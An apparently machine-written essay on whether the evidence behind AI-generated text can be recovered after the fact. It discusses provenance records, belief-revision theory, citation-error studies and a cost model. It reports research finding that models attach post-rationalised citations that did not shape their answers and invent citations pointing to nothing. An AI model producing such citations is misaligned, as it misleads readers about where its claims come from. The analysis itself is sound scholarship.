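# Whether the evidence behind AI-generated text can be recovered afterwards, and when checking fails at scale

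## What links a text to its evidence

Readers judge a factual text partly by the evidence behind it. A footnote, a quotation or a pointer to a dataset lets them trace a statement to its source. Text from a language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, often has no such pointers, or has pointers that nobody has checked. Many people think this can be fixed later, because an auditor or a careful reader can search for the sources once the text is finished. On this view, leaving the links between statements and evidence unrecorded does little harm.

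Everyday use of AI tools already relies on this assumption. In *Co-audit*, Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues at Microsoft (2023) describe work with an AI assistant as a cycle in which the user writes a request, the model returns a response, often with a warning that it may contain errors, and the user then audits the response. They use "audit" to mean a systematic review of that one piece of content. In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) recommend that, for most high-stakes uses, the model draft first and a later step attach the citations.

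*Who Wrote This?* (2026) recommends keeping draft histories, notes and source records as the work goes along, rather than trying to reconstruct the writing process from the finished prose. The paper is about detecting AI authorship, which is a separate question from what evidence supports a text's statements, but the advice applies to both.

### Claims, sources and the steps between them

A *claim* is one statement in a text that someone can check by itself. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, start from the "standalone proposition", a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret knowing only the time at which it applies. "He was 25 years old" doesn't qualify, because the reader can't tell who he is. "George Harrison was 25 years old" doesn't qualify either, because it leaves out the historical context. Adding that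 he was this age when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out solves the problem. So a checker usually has to rewrite some sentences before checking them.

A *source* is anything a writer could take a claim from or a checker could test a claim against. A *transformation* is any step that turns source material into new text, such as quoting, summarising, merging two accounts or inferring something that neither states. A *provenance record* is an account, made while a text is being produced, of its inputs and the steps applied to them.

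The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published a general format for provenance records. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) describes them in terms of entities (a document, a dataset), activities (translating, revising) and agents, meaning the people, organisations or programs that bear responsibility. It calls a transformation a derivation. W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) gives the example of a blogger named Betty, who suspects an error in a newspaper's chart of crime figures and retrieves its provenance record. The record shows that Derek, who works at Chart Generators Inc, combined a government dataset with a list of regions and then drew the chart from the result. This lets Betty look for the fault in the dataset, the grouping by region or the drawing.

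*Who Wrote This?* points out that even a valid cryptographic signature on such a record does not establish that the recorded history is true or complete.

### Four evidential links

Suppose a city council asks for a briefing on transport, and a language model writes, "The new bus lanes have cut journey times on Route 9 by 18 per cent." The model had two news stories in its input, one from the *Courier* and one from the *Evening Post*. Both reporters took the figure from the same bus company press release. The briefing gives no source for the sentence. A year later, a checker examines the briefing.

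An *evidential link* is any of four relations between a claim and its evidence. The checker would need different material to establish each one.

*Support* holds when a source gives good reason to accept the claim, whether or not the writer used that source. The checker therefore needs only the claim and a good source. Journey-time data from the city's traffic office would support the sentence even if nobody involved in the briefing had seen it. Rashkin and colleagues test part of this by asking whether an ordinary hearer would agree to the statement "According to P, s", where P is the source and s the claim. "According to the *Courier*, the new bus lanes have cut journey times on Route 9 by 18 per cent" passes. But Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave the quality of the source to other measures, and a bus company has an obvious interest in a flattering figure. The checker therefore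 has to judge the source as well as whether it matches the claim. Of the four links, support is the least affected by delay, since good evidence for a claim may appear long after the claim itself.

*Reliance* holds when the source shaped the claim as it was written. Philosophers draw the same distinction for beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, a person can have a good reason for a belief without holding the belief for that reason. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) applies the distinction to citations, calling a citation faithful only if the model had retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. Suppose a model writes that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a page that confirms it. The output would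 be the same whether the model drew the fact from the page or produced it from its training and then attached a page that agreed. In the second case, the citation is *post-rationalised*.

To trace the bus-lane sentence, the checker would have to know what was in the model's input and would ideally have the model too. She could then remove the *Courier* story, run the model again and see whether the sentence changed. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) sets out this procedure and distinguishes retrieved, cited and influential sources, since a model that receives ten passages and cites two may still have been influenced by the other eight. A source's presence in the input is weak evidence that the text derives from it. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas; one would not normally say that the painting derives from that paint. Faizan and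 Alharthi also warn that an unchanged answer does not show that a document had no effect. With the *Courier* story removed, the *Evening Post* would still supply the 18 per cent figure, so the sentence might not change even if the model had used the *Courier*.

Two sources are *independent* when they do not both derive from the same earlier source. The *Courier* and the *Evening Post* both took the figure from the same press release, so they are not independent, although they seem so to a reader of the briefing who later finds both stories. To discover this, a checker must trace both stories back to their common source, using the press release if it survives, or else shared phrasing, a shared mistake or a reporter's memory. If she finds no common source, the stories may be independent, or she may have missed the source they share.

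W3C's format has no core relation for independence, so a user would have to infer it from the recorded derivations, which would need to go back far enough. A log of the model's inputs would show two newspaper stories, but tracing them any further would require records from the newspapers. In Betty's case, the provenance data came from several parties, including the newspaper, the chart company and the government agency. A council with one AI system that kept proper records would have only its own part of the chain.

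*Origin* is who first asserted the claim, and when. To establish it, the checker needs the dated press release and some reason to think that nothing earlier exists. The nearest concept in PROV-DM is the primary source, which someone with direct experience of the topic produces at the time, without hindsight. The two can differ, because a press officer may be the first to publish a figure without knowing how it was measured. W3C's example of a primary source is the journal of a pharmacist in Napoleon's army, which Charles Joseph Minard "probably" used for his 1869 map of Napoleon's 1812 march on Russia. Someone reconstructed that link long afterwards, so it is uncertain.

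### How a model comes by its statements, and when it cites

Developers train a language model by adjusting its parameters, a very large set of numbers, until it predicts well how pieces of text continue. The model then produces text a fragment at a time, and each fragment depends on the parameters and on the text in the model's input. A claim can therefore come from training, from a passage in the input, or from a blend of the two. If it comes from training, there may be no single document to point to. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a search fetches passages relevant to the user's question, and the system adds them to the input before the model answers. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) note in their survey, *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, that a developer still has to add a mechanism that refers the reader to the fetched documents. What the model learned in training also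 still affects its answer, so a sentence that matches a fetched passage may not have come from it.

Citations can enter at two moments. In what Saxena and colleagues call generation-time citation, the model produces the text and the citation markers together in one pass. In post-hoc citation it finishes a draft first, and a separate pass goes through the whole draft and the available evidence to add citations or verify them. The later pass can look for a source for each claim with the complete text in view, much as a student might footnote an essay the night before the deadline. (Of the 126 approaches using outside sources that Schreieder and colleagues counted, 18 per cent search for evidence only after the answer exists.)

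Wallat and colleagues argue that citations found in a separate search after the answer is written are unfaithful by design, because they do not reflect how the model arrived at the answer. Asking the model to cite sources as it writes makes faithful citations possible but does not guarantee them.

An *after-the-fact check*, or post hoc verification, is any attempt to establish an evidential link once the text is finished. A member of the public who holds the council's briefing has only the text and whatever a search engine turns up. An engineer at the company that runs the model may also have the model, the input and the settings. *C²-Cite* (2026) describes methods that trace a finished answer back to its sources by analysing the model's internal signals, such as its attention patterns, which only the engineer can access. A company that has kept the input and the settings has in effect kept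 part of a provenance record.

### Three aims of a check

People who ask for a check may want quite different things from it, and whether the evidence can wait depends on which.

One aim is to learn whether a claim is true, such as whether the bus lanes cut journey times by 18 per cent. For this purpose support matters most, and how the sentence got into the briefing hardly matters. The checker can ignore both newspapers and go straight to the traffic office. Independence matters only when she has to weigh testimony, because two stories from one press release should count once.

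Another aim is to learn why the text contains the claim. If the bus company withdraws its figure, the council has to find out which of its documents use that figure and which decisions followed from it. The traffic office's data cannot show this, even if they also show a fall of 18 per cent. The council needs to establish reliance and origin, as does anyone who has to answer for a mistake or wants to stop the system from repeating it.

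The remaining aim is to certify a whole document. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, observe that checkers assess reliability claim by claim, while readers usually take in the document as a whole. If the briefing contains forty claims and the checker has time for five, she has made a *partial check*, and she still has to decide how much evidence five good results provide about the other thirty-five. She could also confirm every sentence in a summary without noticing that it leaves out important information, which Gordon and colleagues count among the mistakes an audit should catch.

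It is easy to check one thing and report the result as a check of another. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) analyses this mistake in AI-produced research, where software often does the checking. The paper distinguishes between the claim in the author's text, the artefact that the software runs, and the verdict. When a proof-checking program accepts a proof, the formal theorem follows from the axioms, but the program cannot determine whether that theorem is the one the author stated. Checks on sources can go wrong in the same way. Someone may confirm that the *Courier* printed the 18 per cent figure and mark the sentence as verified without checking whether the figure is correct.

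### What "at scale" means

A checker with one sentence to verify and a free afternoon could probably settle most of this by ringing the bus company, reading the press release and asking the council's technicians for the model's input. The doubts about checking afterwards concern what happens as the amount of text grows, and it grows in more than one way.

Documents get longer and contain more claims. Bańka and Chudziak stress that a model can generate claims far more easily than people can check them. A reviewer with time to check five claims covers half of a ten-claim summary but only one-sixteenth of an eighty-claim report. The number of documents also grows, which Gordon and colleagues already listed in 2023 among the open problems for checking tools, since AI lets each person produce more content that somebody has to audit.

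Rewriting steps also multiply. An assistant condenses the briefing into a note for the mayor, the note becomes a slide, and next year another model takes the slide as input. Any of these steps can drop a qualification such as "according to the bus company" or "on weekday mornings". *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) describes a similar loss in scientific papers, where writing compresses the author's network of claims and reasons into linear prose and discards information. Human and AI verifiers cannot easily check what the author has not recorded. An organisation can in principle pay for more checking time when documents become longer or more numerous, but repeated rewriting can remove the material a checker would examine.

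## The case for finding the evidence later

Most people can't say where they learned most of what they know. Someone who believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia has probably forgotten which teacher or atlas she learned it from, but nobody thinks she should therefore give up the belief. If she doubts it, she can look it up. People who see no need to record which evidence supports each claim in a text can make the same argument. Nobody will ever ask for the evidence behind most claims, and when somebody does, any good source will usually do. Sometimes the text itself contains the evidence. Anyone can rerun a machine-checked proof, for example, without knowing how its author found it.

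In the 1980s and 1990s, philosophers and AI researchers argued over a closely related view in belief revision, the study of how a rational agent should change its beliefs as information comes in. On the "foundations" approach, an agent may hold a belief only while it has a satisfactory reason for it, so it has to keep track of its reasons. On the "coherence" approach, an agent may hold a belief as long as it fits with the agent's other beliefs, wherever it came from. Harman (1986), in *Change in View*, and Gärdenfors (1990), in *The Dynamics of Belief Systems*, took the coherence side.

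Harman held that a person may go on accepting something until she has a special reason to stop, and that forgetting why she first accepted it is not such a reason. If it were, most of what people believe would be irrational, which he thought absurd. A council with ten years of briefings on file is in much the same position. It no longer knows where most of the sentences came from, but few of them have caused trouble, and it would be foolish to delete them all just because their sources are unknown.

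### Gärdenfors's three arguments

In *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (1992), Jon Doyle, an AI researcher who had built a system for recording reasons, set out the coherence side's arguments to answer them. He reports that Gärdenfors had three complaints about keeping reasons.

One argument for finding the evidence later is that keeping track of where beliefs come from takes too much effort. Gärdenfors called it "intellectually extremely costly" and thought the benefits far smaller. Agents sometimes find that a reason was bad, and the 1992 reprint of Gärdenfors's paper gives the example of a measuring instrument that turns out to be faulty. But this doesn't happen often. As long as an agent doesn't take on beliefs without justification, the great majority will stay justified whether or not it has recorded the reasons for them.

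Critics also object that the foundations approach doesn't describe how people actually hold beliefs. Experiments have found that people rarely remember the reasons for their beliefs, and often keep a belief after the evidence for it has been discredited. Harman took this to mean that people don't keep track of what justifies their beliefs, and so can't tell when new information undermines an old one.

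The most ambitious of the three arguments is that an agent can sometimes work out its reasons afterwards. Any agent that revises its beliefs must be more willing to give up some than others. Gärdenfors calls this ordering *epistemic entrenchment*, with the most entrenched beliefs given up last. He argued that the ordering can reveal which beliefs depend on which others.

In his example, an agent believes that it is raining (r) and that Oscar wears his hat if it rains, and therefore believes that Oscar is wearing his hat (h). The agent then has to stop believing r. Should it still believe h?

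Suppose an agent believes that it is raining (r) and that Oscar is wearing his hat (h). Believing r is equivalent to believing both "r or h" and "r or not h", so to stop believing r, the agent must give up at least one of them, and it gives up whichever is less entrenched. If rain is Oscar's only reason for wearing a hat, the agent gives up "r or h", and must also give up h, because h implies "r or h". If Oscar wears his hat in all weathers, the agent gives up "r or not h" instead and can keep h. So anyone who could inspect the entrenchment ordering could tell whether the belief about the hat depended on the belief about the rain, even though the agent never wrote that down.

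Gärdenfors discusses a general test, which he took from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, for whether one belief is a reason for another. Belief A is a reason for belief B if the agent holds both and would give up B whenever it gave up A. If this test worked in general, it would greatly help anyone who wants to leave the evidence until later, because they could always recover the reasons.

### A system that keeps its reasons

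Doyle's 1979 reason maintenance system (RMS) stores the reasons for beliefs, which Harman and Gärdenfors thought unnecessary. Each reason is a triple, (inlist, outlist, consequent). The program must hold the consequent if it holds every belief in the inlist and none in the outlist. If both lists are empty, the consequent is a premise, which the program accepts without further support.

The bus lanes from the council's briefing can serve as an example. Take three beliefs:

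- P: the bus company reports an 18 per cent fall in journey times on Route 9.
- T: the traffic office's data show an 18 per cent fall.
- J: journey times on Route 9 have fallen by 18 per cent.

The program stores four reasons: ({}, {}, P), ({}, {}, T), ({P}, {}, J) and ({T}, {}, J). It therefore holds all three beliefs, P, T and J. Suppose the bus company retracts its figure and somebody deletes ({}, {}, P). The program drops P, because nothing else supports it, but keeps J, because ({T}, {}, J) still applies. If the traffic office later finds a fault in its sensors and somebody deletes ({}, {}, T), the program drops both T and J.

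The program also requires every belief to trace back to premises without circular reasoning. If J and P were each the only reason for the other, the program would accept neither. Two newspaper articles that cite only each other should be treated the same way.

The outlist lets the program hold a belief by default. Doyle uses it to write Harman's principle as a recorded reason. With the triple ({}, {"J has been directly challenged"}, J), the program believes J until somebody directly challenges it. An agent that records its reasons can therefore be as reluctant to revise its beliefs as Harman wants.

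Doyle complains that Gärdenfors gave no figures for the computational resources that keeping records requires, and never compared them with what his own method requires. When every outlist is empty, updating the beliefs in RMS takes, at worst, time proportional to the cube of the number of beliefs that the reasons mention, and usually much less. With non-empty outlists, the time can grow exponentially. Revising beliefs by a fixed entrenchment ordering can also take exponential time.

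A fixed ordering wouldn't serve Gärdenfors's purpose anyway, because an ordering that reveals the agent's reasons has to change whenever they do. If an ordering did capture everything in the reasons, one could translate the reasons into the ordering and use it to compute every revision. Revising this way could not take fundamentally less work than the most efficient way of revising from the reasons themselves. Keeping the ordering up to date should therefore take roughly as much work as keeping the reasons up to date. It could take less only if the ordering left out some of what the reasons contain, or if translating between the two itself took a lot of work. Doyle admits that he can't analyse the amount of work precisely, so his conclusion is conditional. Still, it is awkward for anyone who hopes to recover reasons in full without having done the work of storing them.

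A worse problem with the test for reconstructing reasons is that it fails when a belief has two independent reasons. In the bus example, J rests on both P and T. If either is given up, J survives because of the other. By the test, then, neither is a reason for J, although they are the only reasons it has. Removing one newspaper story from a model's input can mislead an engineer in the same way. This situation isn't unusual, since careful writers try to find two good sources for a claim.

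RMS also keeps reasons that are not currently in use. After the bus company's retraction, it still stores ({P}, {}, J) and can use it again if the company reinstates its figure. The entrenchment test can't identify that reason, because it applies only to beliefs the agent currently holds. Gärdenfors conceded that the test can also give circular results, making A a reason for B, B for C and C for A, and he hoped for a better definition.

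Later critics went further than Doyle. *Belief revision and epistemology*, by Pollock and Gillies (2000), argues that a proper account of belief revision must appeal to the arguments that support beliefs. *Providing foundations for coherentism* (1999) finds the usual coherence reading of Gärdenfors's formal theory untenable, and traces the problem to neglect of the difference between beliefs an agent has derived and those it has not.

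The psychological argument counts for little here. As Doyle notes, people might well prefer a computer system that reasons differently from them if they do better with it. The experiments also support both sides. Typically, psychologists give people false evidence, then tell them it was false, and find that many still believe what it suggested. *Rethinking the debriefing paradigm* (2012) argues that this is irrational even on the coherence theory, since these people have learned that their grounds were bad. Under Harman's principle, the council should likewise drop the 18 per cent figure if it learns that the figure rested only on a report the bus company has since retracted. But to apply the principle, the council has to know that the figure rested on that report.

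The remaining argument is that keeping complete records takes too many resources, and a modest form of it survives. Doyle showed that full recoverability takes resources, but not that anyone needs it for every belief. He says himself that recording reasons doesn't commit an agent to using them all the time. If people rarely have to go back to the evidence, and can usually find some when they do, keeping complete records may still be a waste. Whether they can find it is partly an empirical question, and scholars have tried to find such evidence.

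### Rebuilding a chain of citations

Inclusion body myositis is a muscle disease. Many researchers have believed that β amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, also forms in patients' muscle fibres and injures them. At least 200 journal articles had stated this belief before Greenberg (2009) investigated the evidence for it in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*.

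Greenberg, a neurologist, searched 766 papers and found 242 that addressed the claim. He extracted their statements about it, along with the 675 citations attached to those statements, and classed each citation as supportive, neutral or critical. A colleague checked the extraction for 17 per cent of the papers, including all those that reported experimental data on the claim. Greenberg then mapped the papers as points and the citations as arrows between them, so that he could follow any chain of citations from a recent article back to the paper where it ended.

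An algorithm like those search engines use to rank pages identified the ten papers with the most authority in the network. Only four contained experimental data on the claim. All four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data without citing each other. A reader who saw four supporting papers would have had less independent evidence than she thought. Greenberg established this years later from published material.

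He also found that six papers with data that weakened or contradicted the claim received only 6 per cent of the 214 citations to experimental papers. Sixty-three per cent of all citation paths ran through one review article, which had no new data. Some authors had strengthened the claim as they passed it on. For example, authors used 37 citations to support a version in which β amyloid builds up early, before other abnormalities appear. Nine of those citations led to papers with no statement on the timing, and others led to papers that had proposed it only as a hypothesis.

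This is a strong example of the value of after-the-fact checking, and the method also works on other subjects. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a similar analysis of surgery to remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. The analysis found that 51 follow-up studies cited one another heavily, while an article doubting the operation's effectiveness received only two citations.

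Greenberg, though, relied on an imperfect provenance record that already existed. The authors he was criticising had added citations as they wrote, and journals and libraries had kept the papers. His network also shows what each author cited, which may not be what persuaded the author. Examining one claim meant reading several hundred papers.

*Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* (Puy, Linga and colleagues, 2025) examines two figures that researchers often put in the opening lines of papers on water: that irrigation produces 40 per cent of the world's crops and that it accounts for 70 per cent of the world's freshwater withdrawals. The nine authors compiled 3,693 documents, going back to 1966, that stated one of the figures or had been cited for it. They retrieved texts electronically or on paper, and when a document cited another for the figure, they added that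 one too.

Roughly 80 per cent of the citation paths for the crop figure, and 60 per cent of those for the water figure, ended in a document that gave neither data nor a source, or that didn't contain the figure. Another 11 per cent ended in documents that Puy and colleagues couldn't obtain. The earliest source with its own calculation for the crop figure was a book by L'vovich, published in Russian in 1974, which estimated that 40 per cent of the grain supply in 2000 would need to come from irrigation. As far as anyone can tell, then, the number began as a forecast about grain. Only one document in the network cites the book, and Puy and colleagues think the book probably did little to spread the belief. They could not say with confidence how the figure became widely accepted.

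They could still test whether it was right. Using available datasets and models, they recalculated both figures and varied the uncertain inputs. Irrigation's share ranged from 18 to 50 per cent for wheat and maize, the two grains they used to test the crop figure, and from 45 to 90 per cent for water withdrawals. The case for finding evidence later is strongest here, because the test didn't require knowing where the original numbers came from.

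### The citations that people do record

Another problem with relying on recorded evidence is that the records are bad. Medical researchers have measured this since the 1980s by sampling references and checking whether each source supports the sentence that cites it. They call a mismatch a "quotation error", even when the author hasn't quoted the source directly.

Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, pooled 46 such studies covering about 32,000 quotations. They estimate that 16.9 per cent of quotations are wrong in some way, and that about half of these errors are serious. In one serious case, an author claimed that a certain kind of memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, but cited sources that didn't mention the syndrome. Less serious errors include a reference to "42 patients" where the source had described 42 abscesses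 in 40 patients. The error rate has not improved over the period studied.

The exact error rate is uncertain. Results vary so much between studies that a new one could plausibly find anything from 5 to 46 per cent, and they also depend on whether errors are divided by the number of quotations or the number of references. An earlier review, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), put the rate at 25.4 per cent. Some studies had reported only the number of references, which is often lower than the number of quotations because authors often cite the same reference more than once. When Baethge and Jergas estimated the missing numbers of quotations and reanalysed the older studies, the rate fell to 17.0 per cent. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* made a similar correction to a smaller set of studies and found a rate of 14.5 per cent.

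Human authors who cite as they write still make enough citation errors that careful readers have to check. Defenders of finding the evidence later can fairly ask why authors should record citations as they write if someone has to repeat the work anyway. A recorded citation shows the checker where to look, and Baethge and Jergas report that double-checking one is often straightforward. Even an incorrect citation may show where the author went wrong. But it would be unfair to compare AI text with citations added later to human text with perfect citations, because human citations contain errors too.

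### Letting the model write first

Saxena and colleagues recommend drafting first for most high-stakes uses, based on an experiment. In September 2025 they compared four methods that cite while writing with four that add citations to a finished draft. All but one used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. They tested the methods on four collections, though not every method on every one. ALCE contains questions to answer from short documents, LongBench-Cite contains questions to answer from long documents, REASONS contains sentences from scientific papers, and FEVER contains factual claims to verify. Each collection suited one way of citing, so the researchers adapted it for the other. With ALCE, for example, they produced answers without citations and had the after-the-fact methods add the citations.

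They scored the citations against a list of correct ones. "Correctness" combines the share of a method's citations that were right with the share of the right citations that it found, so a method can't score well by citing everything or by making one safe choice. "Coverage" is the share of correct citations that appear in the response. The table gives both scores for the most elaborate method of each kind and for a simpler pair of methods in which a search fetches passages before the model cites them.

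| Collection | Method | While writing: correctness / coverage | Afterwards: correctness / coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | elaborate | 21% / 37% | 42% / 75% |
| ALCE | simple search | 32% / 34% | 34% / 62% |
| LongBench-Cite | elaborate | 12% / 65% | 12% / 78% |
| LongBench-Cite | simple search | 17% / 58% | 9% / 78% |
| REASONS | elaborate | 27% / 97% | 26% / 99% |
| REASONS | simple search | 28% / 80% | 27% / 81% |
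| FEVER | elaborate | 94% / 27% | 77% / 74% |
| FEVER | simple search | 77% / 70% | 67% / 75% |

On ALCE, the elaborate method that cited afterwards did about twice as well on both measures as the one that cited while writing. On FEVER, the elaborate method that cited while writing appears to have traded completeness for precision, with 94 per cent correctness but only 27 per cent coverage of the correct citations. That low coverage was specific to the one method, since the simple search method also cited while writing and covered 70 per cent. The contrast was less marked between the two simpler methods. Citing afterwards had better coverage on all four collections, though by only one point on REASONS, and its correctness was slightly better on ALCE and worse on the other three.

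Whether the model could search mattered more than when it added citations. On FEVER, when the model cited while writing, correctness rose from 27 per cent without search to 77 per cent with it.

Two of the results are hard to interpret. The paper defines coverage and recall (the share of correct citations found) in nearly the same words, yet on REASONS the elaborate method that cited while writing scored 97 per cent for coverage and 31 per cent for recall. On ALCE, the after-the-fact method without search scored 88 per cent for correctness, far above every method with search, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that search drives accuracy. It would be unwise to rely on any single figure.

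Two university library staff with experience of checking AI citations also rated 100 outputs for each pairing of method and collection. They counted an answer as correct only if the cited evidence backed every claim in it. By that standard, 78 per cent of answers with citations added afterwards were correct, against 69 per cent of those with citations made during writing. They found invented citations, which pointed to nothing in the reference collection, in 37 per cent of cases with the first method and 41 per cent with the second. On average, citing afterwards did better, but both methods performed poorly with this model.

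Under all of these measures, a citation scored well if the source supported the claim or appeared on the list of correct sources. None of them tested whether the model had relied on that source when it wrote the claim.

In Schreieder and colleagues' count of citation methods that use outside sources, only 18 per cent look for evidence after the answer is finished, while 58 per cent fetch it beforehand. In another 20 per cent the user supplies the evidence with the question, and in 4 per cent the model decides while writing when to search. The after-the-fact methods are mainly for answering questions. The survey covers research published up to February 2025, so it doesn't measure how often people in offices write first and look for sources later.

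### What waiting costs

Gärdenfors's remark that justifications rarely fail suggests a simple way to compare the two policies. Let r be the cost of recording the evidence for one claim when the text is made, R the cost of recovering it later, and p the probability that anyone will need to recover it. Recovery fails with probability u, and failure causes a loss L.

A writer who records pays r for every claim. A writer who waits pays nothing at first. With probability p she pays R for a search, and if the search fails she bears the loss L as well. Her expected cost per claim is p(R + uL), so waiting is cheaper when

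p(R + uL) < r.

In an invented example, recording the evidence for a claim takes a person one minute (r = 1), recovering it later takes thirty (R = 30), and one claim in a hundred ever needs it (p = 0.01). If recovery always succeeds (u = 0), waiting takes an average of 0.3 minutes per claim. For a thousand claims, that is 300 minutes spent on ten searches, compared with 1,000 minutes spent recording evidence that mostly nobody will ask about.

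Now suppose that one recovery in five fails (u = 0.2) and that each failure does as much damage as 500 minutes of work (L = 500). Waiting then takes the equivalent of 0.01 × (30 + 100) = 1.3 minutes per claim, so recording is better. With the other numbers unchanged, recording is better whenever u exceeds 0.14. Puy and colleagues lost 11 per cent of citation paths to missing documents, which would be just below that threshold if it could be treated as a failure rate. The comparison is loose because their figure is per path and covers only one way of failing.

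The formula overstates the case for recording because it assumes that the record will contain the answer when someone needs it. Medical authors' footnotes suggest otherwise. It also overstates the case for waiting, because it assumes that a searcher will notice when her search fails. She may instead find a plausible source and mistake it for the one the writer used.

The council can also use different policies for different claims. A sentence giving the date of the next council meeting has a tiny L, and anyone can check it against the calendar. The 18 per cent figure may be used to justify a million pounds' worth of new bus lanes. Its u will be much lower if the council only needs support for the figure than if it has to establish reliance.

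## The case for recording the evidence as the text is made

The cost comparison assumes that a claim with no recorded source is missing only that source, which somebody can look for later. TsviBT (2025) argues that much more is missing in *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, an essay on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. The essay starts from what people expect of each other when one of them asserts something.

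### What a human assertion offers

People can't check most of what they hear, such as an expert's opinion, a personal story or a report of an obscure observation, so they have to defer to speakers, who can mislead them. According to TsviBT, listeners cope by treating what they hear as assertions. Someone who asserts something vouches that she has good reason to believe it and that it matters to the conversation, and she accepts that others may question her about it later.

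A listener can therefore question the speaker, ask her for an example or for the possibilities she considered and dropped, and compare her account with someone else's. She also risks some of her reputation, because most people keep a rough tally of who has been right about what, which is why they trust one friend about mathematics and another about photography. Her claim still counts in that tally if she explains afterwards that she only pasted in something a model wrote. And if she was passing on what others told her, the listener can trace the claim back to the person who first made it.

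TsviBT holds that text from a language model offers none of this. When the model wrote that the new bus lanes had cut journey times by 18 per cent, perhaps nobody at the council believed it for any reason. If an official asked the model about the sentence a year later, she would get new text, which might not explain how the model produced the original.

TsviBT also worries about what happens when such text spreads. A model tends to produce what many people have already written, without naming any of them. Readers who keep seeing the same unsourced statement may think it reflects a consensus, even though none of them has seen the evidence.

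### Counting one witness twice

TsviBT gives an example of why it matters to be able to trace claims back to their source. David thinks Alice should be ostracised because Carol says she is a liar and Bob says she is a cheat, but Carol and Bob are both relying on what Eve told them.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on evidence, shows how far David could go wrong. Suppose both accusations answer one question, whether Alice is dishonest, and David starts with even odds, 1 to 1. Suppose also that a witness would accuse Alice with probability 0.8 if she is dishonest and 0.2 if she is honest. An accusation is then four times as likely if she is dishonest, so David multiplies his odds by 4, the likelihood ratio, for each independent accusation.

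If Bob and Carol had each watched Alice for themselves, David's odds that she is dishonest would be 1 × 4 × 4, or 16 to 1, a probability of 94 per cent. If both are repeating Eve, he has heard only one accusation, and the odds are 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. By counting Eve twice, David puts the chance that Alice is honest at 6 per cent when it should be 20. If five people repeated Eve and he believed them independent, he would reach odds of 1,024 to 1, when the right answer would still be 4 to 1.

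Often David won't know whether the two reports share a root. If he thinks it as likely as not, the probability that he hears both accusations is 0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.72 if Alice is dishonest, and 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.12 if she is honest. His odds should then be 6 to 1, much closer to the 4 to 1 for a shared root than to the 16 to 1 for separate roots, because two accusations against an honest person are far more likely when both come from one mistaken witness. Even a one-in-ten chance of a shared root lowers the odds from 16 to 1 to below 12 to 1.

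A missing record does harm even when the sources are independent, because someone who can't rule out a common origin has to discount good evidence along with bad. Bob and Carol could easily have added "Eve told me", and David would then have known that both reports came from her. The reporters at the *Courier* and the *Evening Post* could just as easily have mentioned the press release.

### Replies to the testimony argument

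Many readers who commented on the essay disagreed with it. One objected that most writing is about the world, and that what matters to a reader is how accurately it describes the world, whoever or whatever wrote it. Another said that the advice amounts to checking dubious sources before citing them, and that this applies to people as much as to machines.

A third commenter illustrated the disagreement with two hypothetical posts. One is a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem in arithmetic. The other is a collection of first-person accounts of human rights abuses, gathered by interviewing Vietnam veterans in nursing homes. If a language model wrote both, the interviews would be worthless, but the number would be as valuable as before because anyone can verify that it disproves the conjecture.

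The number needs only support, which anyone can compute, while the value of the interviews depends entirely on their origin. Most claims in a council briefing fall somewhere between. The traffic office's data could settle the 18 per cent figure without help from the person who wrote it down, but no such record exists for "residents at the March meeting were mostly in favour", unless somebody took minutes. The testimony argument is strong for claims like the one about the meeting and weak for claims like the traffic figure.

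A person can also supply the testimony that a model can't. One commenter imagined someone who asks a model to summarise a document, checks the summary closely against the original and posts it with a note saying she thinks it does a good job. The note is her testimony, and she has staked her reputation on it. TsviBT grants that the objection weakens the more a person reworks the generated text. The objection holds even if models have minds, because the text is still not the testimony of the person who posts it.

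Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, finds that machines can't give testimony under the usual theories, for three reasons: a machine has no intention to tell anyone anything, nobody can hold it responsible as a rational agent, and people can rely on it but can't strictly trust it, since it can't betray them. He accepts all of this, but people do learn things from conversations with machines, so he proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony". An output belongs to it if it states or implies a proposition, an AI system generated and delivered it with no person directly involved, and the listener experiences it much as she would experience being told it by a person.

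A recorded announcement at a railway station fails the second condition because a person composed it. A phone that reads out a brother's text message also fails, because the testimony is the brother's. Freiman's example of a system that passes is Helen, a virtual assistant that answered questions about COVID-19. When asked about vaccines, Helen could produce a sentence no person had thought of, such as one stating that health services had given 2,414,347,324 doses as of 21 June 2021.

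Helen took the number from the World Health Organization's dashboard, so a doubtful listener knew where to check it. A language model answering from its training could produce the same sentence without giving the listener a source to check. Freiman's category covers both cases, so it is a poor guide to whether a reader can trace a claim.

Freiman assigns the responsibility that a human speaker would bear to the people and institutions behind the machine, much as trusting a bridge means trusting the people who built and maintain it. He admits that responsibility is hard to divide when many have contributed to the result, and leaves that question for later work. If the 18 per cent figure is wrong, the fault may lie with the bus company, a reporter, the firm that built the search tool or the official who approved the briefing. Nobody can divide the blame without knowing what each of them contributed,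 which is a reason to keep records.

### How authorship and dates wear away

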